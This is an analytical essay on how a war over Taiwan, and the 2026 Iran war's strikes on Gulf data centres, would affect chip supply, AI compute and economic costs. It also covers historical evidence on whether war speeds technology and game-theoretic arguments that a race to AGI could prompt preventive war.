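TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 facilities in Arizona. Its first fab there has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. Nvidia used 4 nm for Blackwell, but the next generation, Rubin, needs 3 nm, which TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to produce in volume from the second half of 2027. A third fab should reach 2 nm by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

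Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the world made more than three million advanced wafers for the chips of 2025, and that AI chips used 12% of them, or roughly 33,000 wafers a month. TSMC expects Arizona to make tens of thousands of wafers a month, so on paper it could produce the logic dies for all the AI chips of 2025. But AI companies want far more chips now than they did then, and Arizona has other customers. Apple alone is taking more than 100 million chips from the first fab in 2026.

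The Arizona dies will also need packaging nearby. The American company Amkor aims to open a packaging plant in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC wants its own CoWoS lines there before 2029, according to a Korean news report by 정, *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*. If Taiwan were cut off in 2026 or 2027, the United States would have working fabs but few ways to package their dies into finished AI chips. By 2029 it could probably make a modest supply of these chips from start to finish.

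By 2030 the United States should depend less on Taiwan for chips, though it will still be far from independent. TSMC estimates that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are complete, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, which doesn't say when that will be. Samsung is building two fabs in Texas, and Intel is expanding in Arizona. Jacobs reports that the United States will still make only about 10% of the world's chips of all kinds in 2030. President Trump has said he expects 50% by the end of his term in January 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the construction schedules.

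### Installed chips and new chips

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million during 2026. The amount of compute that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown.

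Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects to add 130 in the coming year, but war stops 85% of the new supply. The country receives only 19.5 units and ends the year with 119.5 instead of 230. Its existing compute still works, and its total has grown by about a fifth, but it has only about half the compute it had planned for. At the old pace, it would have gained those 19.5 units in less than three months.

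The gap widens if the war or the damage lasts. With additions growing 2.5-fold a year, the country would have expected to add another 325 units in the second year, for a total of 555. If it keeps receiving only 19.5 units a year, it will have 139, a quarter of the expected total.

The 130 units are a cautious estimate, because Nvidia's expected 2026 output is about 150% of the January stock. The 85% is only an illustration. If war began before Arizona had packaging plants, the actual loss in the first months could be larger, though stocks of finished chips held outside Taiwan would partly offset it for a while.

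A shortage would also give more control over compute to the companies that already own most of it. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If new chips stopped arriving, start-ups and universities could hardly buy their own and would have to rent from these owners at prices raised by the shortage. AI developers could still improve their software and move chips from serving customers to research, so AI progress would slow less than compute growth.

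### Blockade, invasion and settlement

In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would stop traffic to and from the island but leave the fabs standing. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Beijing might present this as a bureaucratic matter, for example by announcing a new customs authority to inspect every shipment. The fabs could not ship finished chips or receive the fuel, chemicals and spare parts they need. But chips are light and very valuable, so if Beijing stopped only ships, TSMC could keep exporting by air for as long as its supplies lasted. Production could resume fairly soon after a blockade ended, because the machines and most of the engineers would still be there.

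An invasion would probably shut down the fabs for years, even if neither side targeted them. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites, cyberattacks could cut power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. Someone might also disable the fabs on purpose. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) notes that a US Army journal has published a proposal to bomb them if China invades, and that American officials have considered plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers. ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely.

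China would gain little by capturing the fabs intact. The fabs would need a steady supply of foreign parts, chemicals and software, and the governments that control those exports would presumably block them.

TSMC's construction in Arizona is the best guide to how long replacing destroyed fabs would take. The company chose the site in 2020, and its first fab there reached volume production in late 2024. By December 2022 it had begun building a second fab, which it expected to start production in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). That date slipped to 2028, and in January 2026 the company moved it up to the second half of 2027, as The Tribune reported in *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The building was ready in 2025. Equipment installation was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Engineers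 then have to get the line to produce usable chips consistently.

Each of these fabs therefore takes four to five years from decision to volume production. Governments at war could speed this up by spending more and waiving permits. But TSMC had the help of its intact operations in Taiwan when it built in Arizona, and after an invasion every country would be competing for ASML's machines and the same few thousand experienced engineers. Fabs already under construction would help sooner. If the invasion came in 2028, for instance, the second Arizona fab would already be producing chips and the third would be partly equipped. Replacing all of Taiwan's capacity would take much longer than five years.

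In a settlement, the fabs keep running and governments bargain over who gets the chips. Taipei might accept some control by Beijing in return for peace, or Washington might reduce its support for Taiwan in return for guaranteed supplies. Governments already trade access to chips in smaller ways. In a January 2026 trade deal with the United States, Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). A new US rule could let China buy up to a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Progress estimates that these would provide about four times the computing power China could make for itself in a year.

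After a settlement, the world's compute would keep growing, but more of it might go to China. Neither side could fully rely on the arrangement, because Beijing could threaten to withhold chips, and the United States and its allies could threaten to withhold the machines, chemicals and software that the fabs need.

The table shows the three cases for the country with 100 units of compute and 130 on order, assuming deliveries would have come evenly through the year.

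| Case | Assumption | Compute after one year | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | All 130 units arrive | 230 | Rapid growth continues |
| Blockade | 85% of supply stops for six months, then returns in full | About 175 | Recovery within months |
| Invasion, fabs destroyed | 85% of supply stops all year | 119.5 | Shortage lasts for years |
| Settlement | A quarter of the country's supply goes to China | 197.5 | Growth continues, with a smaller lead over China |

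### What the war would cost

The best-known estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics, which in 2024 put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion. Its February 2026 version puts the first-year cost at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP. American GDP would fall by 6.6%, China's by 11%, Japan's by 14.7% and South Korea's by 23%. It assumes Taiwan would lose 40%, based on other modern wars. A June 2026 update raised the American loss to 7.3% and lowered the world's to about 8%, according to Rambler's *Подсчитаны потери ЕС при возможном военном конфликте США и КНР*.

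Bloomberg Economics adds up the damage from lost chips, lost trade and falling markets. Its scenario assumes that the world loses all of Taiwan's chip production, that China stops exporting its own simpler chips, and that factories which use chips cut output in proportion to the shortage. Outside China, production of advanced electronics falls by 75% and production in other chip-using industries, such as cars, falls by 65%. In the same scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, American allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, and financial uncertainty rises about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

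Some of these assumptions could make the total too high. The authors think the fighting would plausibly last a few months, but they calculate the cost for a full year. Companies with stockpiles could keep working for a time, and some could redesign products to use other chips. The Columbian printed the 2024 version with a note that how far other producers could replace Taiwan's chips is a key uncertainty.

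Other assumptions could make the total too low. The model leaves out Chinese bans on exports of critical minerals, strikes on the American or Chinese mainland and any use of nuclear weapons. If every industry that depends on chips stopped entirely, the world would lose more than 15% of GDP. The paper also warns that American markets and investment now depend heavily on optimism about AI, so a crash could be worse than the model implies.

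In Bloomberg's milder blockade scenario, output of advanced electronics falls by 60%, output of cars and home appliances falls by about 30%, and Taiwan's GDP falls by 12.5% (羅, 2026, *川普炮艦外交失焦！台灣淪亞洲「戰略破口」 彭博揭5大可能路徑*).

A confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated a larger loss for the United States. Jacobs reports that it forecast an 11% fall in American output if chips from Taiwan stopped arriving. The study reportedly put China's loss at 16%. Because the full study is not public, outsiders cannot check how it treated stockpiles, substitutes or the length of the disruption. The exact numbers also deserve some caution because the trade group's members stood to gain from the chip subsidies that Congress passed that year. Still, in both estimates China loses a larger share of its output than the United States.

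### Would the United States or China lose more?

In AI alone, the United States has more growth to lose. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. But Huawei now gets most of its logic dies from SMIC, a foundry in mainland China, so a war over Taiwan would not directly stop that supply. If a war cut Nvidia's 2026 output by 85%, Nvidia would still make about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or four times Huawei's total, compared with about 26 times in peacetime. If Nvidia's supply stopped completely, China would add more compute than the United States.

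Even then, the United States would keep its existing stock of AI chips. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10% to China. If those shares hold for the world's roughly 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the United States would have about 24 million more than China. Huawei would need 27 years to make that many at its 2026 rate of production, or about four years if it doubled its output every year.

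Such rapid growth is unlikely, because Huawei doesn't have enough memory. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use foreign high-bandwidth memory, mostly from a stockpile that will run out by the end of the year. A war would make it harder to smuggle in more from South Korea. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's peacetime output until 2028. Its foundry also won't be able to make circuits denser than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

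China also depends on Taiwan more than one might guess from Huawei's new chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Those chips came from the same supply chain as American ones, and Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained dies from TSMC. A war would probably stop legal imports too, because the US requires H200 exporters to certify that sales to China do not reduce supplies to American customers.

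Outside AI, China looks more vulnerable than the United States. Epoch AI used national accounts to trace which industries use chips, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as the United States. China makes a large share of the world's phones, computers and appliances, and its factories need foreign chips for many of them. A long war could therefore hurt China's economy more than the American economy, even if it slowed American AI more than Chinese AI.

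How each government weighs those losses could matter as much as their size. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and business representatives acted out a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. They found no good short-term response to the loss of chips. RAND's researchers conclude that the countries best able to withstand the disruption have the advantage. A government that can ration goods and suppress protest may withstand more than one would expect from its economy alone.

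### Does dependence on chips prevent war?

Many people in Taiwan believe that their chip industry protects them, an idea known as the "silicon shield". According to this idea, China will not attack because it would lose the chips and trade that its economy needs, and the United States will defend Taiwan because American companies cannot do without TSMC.

The cost estimates support the argument in the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* that China, as the world's leading trading country, would lose the most from an attack. Pham and Scholten (2026) find that the amount two countries trade matters less for peace than whether they trade goods that nobody else can supply. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy trade with Europe, and it later found other buyers. It could also use the land and minerals it captured. China, however, could not run captured TSMC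 fabs without Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

That argument rules out seizing the fabs as a motive, but China has other reasons to want Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Beijing wanted the island long before large AI models existed, and that Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification. Chinese regulators are also considering banning Chinese companies from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. They would be unlikely to do this if China wanted Taiwan for access to TSMC.

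American export controls may have weakened the shield by denying China the best chips. *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a *Financial Times* column in The Straits Times, argues that China now has less to lose if the supply stops. The technology newsletter Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unbeatable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. The fabs' value to America would then make them a target. China's motive would be preventive, as in the "Arms Race" scenario, but directed at factories instead of territory.

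Pham and Scholten could accept most of this but reply that China's wider economy would suffer badly. An 11% fall in output is a strong reason to wait, unless Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to their survival.

The claim about American protection has a different problem, which is that the United States is trying to end its dependence on Taiwan. Domino Theory warns that moving production to America could give the United States less reason to defend the island. That effect should be small for the next few years, since most packaging will stay in Taiwan until at least 2028. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, expects the opposite effect and objects to the shield itself. He fears that TSMC's huge investment in Arizona will give Americans a stake in Taiwan's security and draw them into a war with a nuclear power over interests that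 matter little to most of them.

The long peace across the Taiwan Strait does not prove that chips deter an attack, because Beijing has had other reasons for caution. Its armed forces have little recent combat experience, and Bloomberg Economics judges that a failed invasion would be catastrophic for a Communist Party that has staked its legitimacy on unification. Chips probably increase the losses Beijing could expect from an attack. Their effect on China should weaken as it builds its own supply chain, and their effect on the United States as the Arizona plants open.

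## Whether war speeds technology up or slows it down

War could speed technology up, because a frightened government pays for research that no company would fund, tolerates failure and makes rival institutions work together. Besides interrupting the supply of chips, it could also slow technology down by taking engineers away from other work, wasting or destroying capital, and breaking off trade and scientific exchange. Economists have found evidence of both effects, mostly in American records of the Second World War and the Cold War.

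### Military money and new technology

Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, traced the history of aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space systems. He concluded that all six would have reached the market much later without military research and purchases.

Ruttan particularly emphasises military purchases. A new technology is usually expensive until producers learn to make it cheaply by making a lot of it, and the American armed forces paid for that stage. As late as 1960, defence and related customers bought almost 80% of American semiconductors. Boeing doubted that a jet airliner would earn back its development costs, until an Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the financing problem and led to the 707. IBM decided to start selling computers because of the Korean War.

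Most of this happened during the Cold War, when the threat of war kept military budgets high but nobody was bombing American factories or blockading American ports. Ruttan's cases are therefore better evidence that military spending speeds technology up than that war does. They are also all successes, and he has no comparison to show what the same engineers would have built in peacetime. War held some civilian technologies back. American stations began commercial television broadcasts in 1941, but the government stopped production of television sets the following year.

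The atomic bomb is better evidence that an actual war can speed up technology. German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in June 1942, built three new cities for it, and tested a bomb three years later. Few peacetime projects of that size have gone from laboratory result to working product so fast.

The bomb was one of dozens of wartime programmes. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, by Gross and Sampat, describes the agency behind the wider effort, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid companies and universities to develop weapons and medical treatments. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) cites another study by Gross and Sampat, which found that this wartime research fuelled the growth of technology clusters after the war and raised innovation in the long term. A cluster can grow partly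 by attracting inventors from elsewhere, so its growth can overstate the gain to the country. Gross and Sampat think parts of the model would be useful in other crises, but warn against generalising too far from the Second World War.

### What mobilisation did to American factories

The economic historian Alexander Field found that the war made US manufacturing as a whole less efficient. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) measures total factor productivity, the output that factories get from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity rose by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, or about 9% in all. The fall was steeper during the fighting. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) puts it at 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth in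 all.

Field blames sudden changes in what factories made. Car plants had to learn to build bombers and tanks, then switch back a few years later. From 1942, shortages led producers to hoard materials and caused production to stop and start. Workers got faster at building each weapon, but most of that skill and much of the specialised machinery lost their value when the orders ended. Between 1941 and 1948, manufacturing capital grew by 6.75% a year, while output per hour of work hardly rose.

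By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, which the country could not produce at home, as *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* recounts. New synthetic rubber plants took about two years to make up most of the loss, even though chemists already knew how to make the material. By comparison, a new chip factory has recently taken four to five years.

Some economists, including Robert Gordon, doubt Field's conclusion, and wartime output is hard to measure. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, there was no inflation in bomber prices. If it was worth only two, part of the higher price was inflation, and productivity was lower than in the first case. There was no ordinary market for bombers to show what a B-29 was worth, and government statisticians assumed that munitions prices stayed flat.

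Field avoids most of this problem by comparing 1941 with 1948. He treats both as peacetime years, because barely 5% of American military spending between 1940 and the end of the war had occurred by December 1941. But he counts government-owned plants as capital, and if many of them stood idle in 1948, he has overstated the fall in productivity. Leaving them out of both years would reduce the fall to about 0.5% a year, which is still poor after the rapid growth of the 1930s. Field also cites research that found lower manufacturing productivity in the first years of the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era military build-ups.

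### Why a project can succeed while the economy suffers

The wartime aircraft industry shows how these results fit together. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used monthly records from 61 American plants to test whether larger orders made them more productive. Simply comparing plants would mislead, because the government tended to give orders to those it expected to perform best. Ilzetzki therefore looked at changes in demand caused by military strategy. If the armed forces suddenly needed more bombers, demand rose for every bomber plant, whatever its record.

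He found that each extra 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The gains in the following year were 60% to 100% larger in plants that had started the war close to full capacity. Those plants had the most reason to change, and they switched to production lines, sent work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism.

Ilzetzki compares a plant's output of one aircraft model with its later output of the same model, whereas Field measures how much manufacturing as a whole produced from all its labour and capital. Average productivity can therefore fall even while every plant improves at its own task, because each change of product returns workers to an early, inefficient stage of learning. A research programme such as the Manhattan Project can also succeed while other work suffers, since it takes only a small share of the country's resources but gets the best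 people and priority for materials.

Fieldhouse and Mertens examined changes in the research budgets of five US agencies from 1948 to 2021, focusing on changes that were not responses to the state of the economy. Extra civilian research raised business productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence that defence research raised it within 15 years. This may be because of secrecy, because defence money goes mostly to developing particular products, or because the gains take longer than 15 years to appear.

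Other researchers are more positive about defence research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rises by 10%, privately funded research there rises by 5% to 6%. The extra private research that follows defence spending also raises productivity. They compare industries across several rich countries and individual firms in France, which makes an effect easier to detect than in a single national total.

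How much these delays matter for AI depends on how far away AGI is. If it is 20 years away, a war that damaged the economy but left behind new laboratories could bring it closer. If it is only a few years away, the disruption would come first, and most of the benefits would arrive too late to speed it up. A narrow, well-supplied project like the Manhattan Project could still advance frontier AI quickly in that time, but its results might stay secret and businesses might see little of them.

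Wars also cut scientists off from one another. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier knowledge and scientific production*, studied the First World War and the boycott of German and other Central Powers scientists that followed it. They found that after 1914 scientists cited recent foreign work less, and produced less basic science and fewer ideas that were used in new technology. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who relied on the best 1% of research as among those who relied on the best 3%. A war between the United States and China would probably do less harm of this kind, because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. But Chinese laboratories still publish many of their models, and researchers in both countries read each other's papers.

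### The Iran war and the Gulf's data centres

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 is the first in which a country has attacked commercial data centres from the air. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes an Iranian news agency's claim that Iran targeted the centre deliberately to learn whether it supported enemy military operations.

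The attacks interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area. That works for a bank's website, but nobody can quickly move a large AI training run if few other sites have enough free chips.

RUSI suggests that Iran may have launched the strikes to scare investors away from the Gulf states, to hurt American technology companies that drive the US stock market, or to disrupt daily life. Iran probably didn't know whether the buildings were used for military work. The US military does run some of its systems, including Anthropic's Claude, on Amazon's cloud, which gives future enemies a reason to attack such sites.

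During the fighting, Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Gulf oil and gas exports, and fuel prices rose sharply. This matters for AI because Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips and their memory, import nearly all their fuel. Qatar also produces roughly a third of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas and ships through the strait. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, among other things, and often have no good substitute. A long closure could therefore slow chip production. Kahn also reports a risk to data traffic, because 17 undersea cables run through the Red Sea, where Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen had renewed their threats.

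Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, reported in May that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar still planned a combined 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity. Half of it would be on a single US–UAE campus, which includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI. Officials told him they would not slow down. The investment company Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead.

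Soliman argues that the Gulf still has cheap energy and patient state investors, and is still well placed to serve customers in South Asia and East Africa. He adds that threatened countries often invest more in strategic industries, as Taiwan did with chips. But Gulf officials have an interest in reassuring investors. The American technology companies were more cautious. Most said little about their plans, and some were waiting to see how the war would end.

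By 6 May, according to Soliman, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and air defences had stopped about 95% of them. The remaining 5% caused about 400 impacts. Data centres are large targets, and an attacker can shut one down by destroying the cooling equipment outside, without damaging the chips.

Companies would add computing capacity more slowly, even in countries that had not been attacked, if the threat of attack pushed them to build data centres underground. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes an American bunker developer who says that an underground data centre costs about twice as much to build as one above ground. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary building.

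### AI kept improving

The war did not visibly slow progress in the best AI models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI ability into one score, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026, eight months after the war began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that this score was above the earlier trend.

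These figures rule out a large immediate slowdown, but they can't show how fast AI would have improved in peacetime. AI systems were doing more and more of the research in 2026, which could have hidden a modest slowdown. Most of the planned Gulf data centre capacity did not exist yet, so a project that stalled in 2026 would mainly reduce the compute available from 2027 or 2028.

The figures also don't show that the war sped up AI development. A faster trend might reflect extra military funding or urgency, but private companies were already spending heavily on AI before the first strike.

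The case is even weaker evidence about a war between the United States and China. Nobody attacked Taiwan's chip factories, so new AI chips kept arriving. Iran hit data centres in the Gulf but none in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. The American economy also stayed on a peacetime footing. In 1944, munitions made up about 40% of American manufacturing output, and in Field's account that kind of upheaval made factories less efficient. China could threaten the chip supply, strike targets much further away than Iran did, and force the United States to mobilise.

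### When a war would speed AI up

A wartime government could not do for AI everything it did for computers and semiconductors, because AI companies already have money and customers. Ruttan doubted in 2006 that private firms would produce the next major technology, because few investors will wait ten or twenty years for a return. He was largely wrong about AI, although it grew out of decades of publicly funded research and runs on chips and networks that the military helped to create. Soliman estimates that one gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs $30 billion to $50 billion. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's prices.

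A government at war could still give AI research priority over other uses of chips, electricity and skilled people. It could waive the permits that delay power stations and order competing companies to share their methods. How much this helped would depend on whether new chips kept arriving.

The country in the earlier example, which has 100 units of compute and loses 85% of its new supply, ends the first year with 119.5 units instead of 230, and the second with 139 instead of 555. If it had planned to use 30% of its compute to develop new AI and the rest to serve customers, keeping development at the planned level would take 58% of all its compute after one year and an impossible 120% after two. If the planned share was 20%, development would need 38% after one year and 80% after two, and would fall short in the third. The government could therefore make up for the lost supply for only a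 year or two by taking compute from customers, though better software could stretch the existing chips further.

A longer war could therefore speed AI up or slow it down, depending on the chip supply. A war of a few months would be too short for a new state programme to achieve much, though it could do lasting damage if it destroyed chip factories. A war of several years would give the programme time, as the Second World War did for the atomic bomb, and extra money and priority could then speed AI up considerably if the chip supply stayed intact. If the supply were cut, the gap between the compute researchers had and what they would have had in peacetime would widen each year.

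Political leaders would also have to believe that AI could decide the war. The United States funded the atomic bomb partly because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Leaders who expected ships, missiles and ammunition to settle a war over Taiwan would send engineers and electricity to the factories that make them, leaving less for AI research. They would be more likely to favour AI if it was already doing most of its own research when the war began, because a few extra months of progress might then produce a decisive weapon. A war could therefore slow AI if it began in 2027 but speed it up if it began in 2032, depending on how close AI seemed to doing most of its own research and whether Taiwan's chip factories still mattered.

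## How AI and less accountable leaders could make war more likely

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If both governments know roughly how a war would end, they can agree on a similar outcome in advance and save lives and money. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives several reasons why they sometimes fail to do this, and two of them apply to AI. First, each government may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may bluff, so both can expect to win. Second, even governments that agree about their strength may fail to reach a deal, because one of them cannot make a promise that it will still want to keep once it has grown stronger. The second, called the commitment problem, is the main reason to think that progress in AI could cause a war.

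### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 a year, such as those from a disputed region. If they fight, the winner keeps all the benefits from then on, but each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 a year because of the war. Each has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 minus 0.1, or 0.4 a year, to each.

Now suppose that one state's chance of winning will jump to 0.9 next year. From then on it could get 0.8 by fighting, so it will accept no less in a peaceful division, and the weakening state will get at most 0.2. To avoid war, the rising state can offer the weakening state everything this year. But if the weakening state gives this year a weight of 0.1 and the future a weight of 0.9, peace is worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to it. Fighting now is worth 0.4, so it attacks while it still has an even chance of winning.

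If the rival's chance of winning will rise only to 0.6, the rival could later get 0.5 by fighting, which leaves up to 0.5 for the weakening state. Peace is then worth up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to the weakening state, so it has no reason to attack.

In the case that ends in war, both states would have been better off with a permanent split of 0.45 to the weakening state and 0.55 to its rival. But a year later the rival could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would demand a new split. War can start this way even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same mechanism lies behind many explanations of war, and that it requires a shift in power that is large and fast compared with the losses from war. The table varies the example to show this.

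| Case | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth | Does the weakening state attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance jumps to 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Rival's chance rises to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Rival's chance reaches 0.9 in eight equal yearly steps | 0.40 | 0.60 | No |
| Even odds of a jump to 0.9 or no change | 0.40 | 0.46 | No |
| Jump to 0.9, but war costs each side 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.46 | No |

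When one state gains power gradually, peace holds because the two states can adjust their bargain slightly every year. The table's figures for peace assume that the rising state offers the most it would be willing to give. If it offered less, war would be more likely than the table shows.

### Why an intelligence explosion fits the model

An intelligence explosion would shift a lot of power in a short time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes 10,000 copies of an AI doing first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival six months behind could soon face systems about five years ahead of its own, measured at the old pace. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider attacking Taiwan because they expect something like this.

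Governments have often considered preventive war in similar circumstances. In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight Russia before it finished rearming. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both countries acquired nuclear weapons without being attacked, so a strong motive for preventive war does not usually lead to one.

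The state that is ahead may also have a motive to attack. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The example gives a possible reason. If the state with AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning now and expects this to fall to 0.5 next year, when its rival catches up, fighting is worth 0.8 to it and peace at most 0.64. It also knows from experience what AGI can do, whereas the state that is behind would have to attack a stronger enemy based on a forecast.

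AI could also cause war through misjudgement, Fearon's other route. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments can count a rival's planes and missiles but cannot reliably measure its AI. Two governments could therefore each believe that AI gives them the advantage. One might even enter a crisis unaware that hackers had already disabled its weapons. If both sides let AI make more military decisions to keep up with each other, leaders would have less time to discover their mistake.

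### Would leaders believe it?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go to war over something that has never existed. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and training an AI looks harmless compared with testing a bomb. In the example, if the only possible outcomes are a jump to 0.9 and no change, the weakening state attacks only if it thinks the jump is more than two-thirds likely. Few leaders have been that confident about any AI forecast.

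Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has also loosened controls on chip exports to China, which would be strange if he took the slogan literally. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that the idea of a race comes mostly from Americans, some of whom have a commercial interest in it.

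Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, gives another reason war might be less likely in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the technology and put it to use faster. In that case, it would want American laboratories to stay open. China might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

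These doubts could fade quickly. Rendall and colleagues think that a preventive attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was already going through an intelligence explosion. According to a passage that the newsletter Import AI highlights from *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the RAND paper, the danger is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because persuading leaders to take superintelligence seriously may lead them either to regulate it or to attack a rival that is developing it.

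Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the debate in the collection, expects better information to make war less likely. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Published test results and measurements of each country's use of computing power and electricity could show roughly how far each has got. AGI itself could then simulate a crisis and show leaders how the other side would probably interpret a blockade or a sanction. She would therefore rather AGI arrive quickly and openly than slowly and in secret.

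Her argument works well against misjudgement, but much less so against the commitment problem. The two states in the example know everything about each other and still fight. If inspectors found that American and Chinese AI were about equally good, both governments could relax. But if they found that one country was about to pull away, the other would learn that it had only a few months left to act. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, objects to the speed as well. Companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety, and he expects governments to do the same when they rush, with less time to resolve any crisis that follows.

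### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

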